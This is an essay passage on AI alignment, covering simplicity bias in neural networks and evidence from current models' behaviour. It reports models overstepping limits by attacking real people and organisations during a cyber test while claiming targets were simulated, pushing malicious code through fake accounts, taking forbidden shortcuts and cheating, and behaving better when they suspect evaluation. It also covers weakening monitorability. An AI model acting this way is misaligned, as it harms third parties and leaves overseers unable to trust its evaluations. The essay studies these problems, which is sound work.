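To get the last column, we draw the three weights independently from the same distribution, symmetric about zero. All three are negative with probability 1/8. The first is positive and the other two negative with the same probability, and in a third of those cases the first is also the smallest in size, which gives 1/24. The same calculation for the second weight also gives 1/24, so the three functions have probabilities in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1.

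The network will probably answer yes to some input it hasn't seen if we count functions, but probably won't if we count weight settings. Suppose the designers wanted it to answer yes when the first feature occurs alone. The chance of getting that function is 33% if we count functions and 20% if we count weight settings. A bias towards simplicity helps only when the function the designers want is among the simplest that fit the data.

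### Evidence that random networks favour simple functions

The three-weight network illustrates a theorem that Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019). The theorem covers networks of this kind with n yes-or-no inputs and random weights. If t is the number of input combinations that get the answer yes, then every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 is equally likely. This is because, once the sizes of the weights are chosen, each of the 2ⁿ patterns of signs gives a different t, and all the patterns are equally likely.

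The network can represent only one function with t = 0 and only n functions with t = 1, but far more with intermediate values of t. A function that gives nearly every input the same output is therefore much more likely, on average, than one with an even mix of outputs. Mingard and colleagues also proved that this bias gets stronger with each added layer of ReLU units in infinitely wide networks.

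An earlier experiment had found a bias towards simple functions in a larger network. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. The network could represent almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions of those inputs. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and recorded which function each one produced.

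Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if all the functions were equally likely. All the common ones had short descriptions. The probabilities closely followed a formula in which the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the rarest are some 39 orders of magnitude less likely. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on part of a function, it predicted the rest well if the function was simple and badly if it was complicated.

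These experiments used random networks, but training doesn't sample networks at random. Valle Pérez and colleagues made what they called an informal assumption that gradient descent picks nearly uniformly among the weight settings that fit the training data. Later work by the same group added qualifications. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a bias towards simplicity doesn't guarantee good generalisation, and will probably make it worse when the data have little structure. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the bias begins to disappear in deep networks with certain activation functions when the initial weights vary too widely.

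This evidence also applies less directly to the debate about goals because training on human feedback starts from a pretrained network, not a random one. Pretraining probably makes "be helpful" a simpler goal for the network, but it could do the same for "say what the rater wants to hear".

The two sides disagree about whether scheming is simple. One commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope argues that a rule which lets the goal be anything is shorter than one which specifies helpfulness, so simplicity and counting favour the same conclusion. Belrose and Pope reply that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues. This fits the bias towards low sensitivity that Hahn and Rofin found in transformers. Deception also takes extra computation, since the system has to keep track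 of both the truth and its cover story. The commenter grants this but answers that the systems in question can already plan and deceive, so they already do most of that computation. Neither side offers a measurement of this extra computation in a large model, so the refined argument doesn't yet give a probability.

In one small experiment, an inductive bias worked in the designers' favour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to collect it. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent didn't learn them. The remedy worked because the researchers knew which wrong rule the agent had learned and could easily create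 cases that ruled it out. This is harder to do for a goal that nobody has noticed.

### What the behaviour of current models adds

Critics of the pessimistic view want more evidence and fewer arguments about what is possible. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares predict alien preferences in future AI systems without offering a theory that data could refute. Researchers can at least run some tests of whether good moral judgement leads to good conduct in current models.

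An incident in July 2026 was an unplanned test of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with the company's usual safeguards against hacking turned off. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

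AISI researchers later recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it correctly said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

The model also often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. A more charitable explanation is therefore that the model cares about people but wrongly believes nobody real is involved. Its answers to direct questions count against this explanation, though a question about harm may prompt the model to consider something it would otherwise have overlooked. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a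 model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems sensible, because a system that acts on convenient, poorly supported beliefs about who is real is dangerous whatever its values are.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret if a model suspects it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated.

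A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will get the same score on every test they recognise. Running more tests of that kind can't show which explanation is right, just as observing one runner more often couldn't show whether they run for enjoyment or for the later benefit. To distinguish the two explanations, testers need to change what the model believes about its situation.

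peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made such a change with one sentence. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 had a very low rate of cheating on the benchmark as a whole, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. These are tentative results from a few days' work, and the comparison used a single task. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint about what the user wanted.

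Nobody yet knows how much such awareness distorts the larger evaluations. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The company said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

The effect could be small or large. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 1% of transcripts, none of them among the 43%. If the model would otherwise have behaved in those 43% as it did in the rest, the true rate is about 1.8%. If it would have misbehaved in all of them, the true rate is 44%. The audit could also overestimate misconduct, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may take more risks, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

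Evaluators have begun to treat this as a limit on what they can conclude. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own assessment the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal some of this awareness, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

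Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity so that it acts less as though it were in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues, who did this and found that the model's outputs became more like those in normal use. If this works on current models, evaluators could run the same audit with and without the alteration to measure how much of a model's good conduct depends on suspecting a test.
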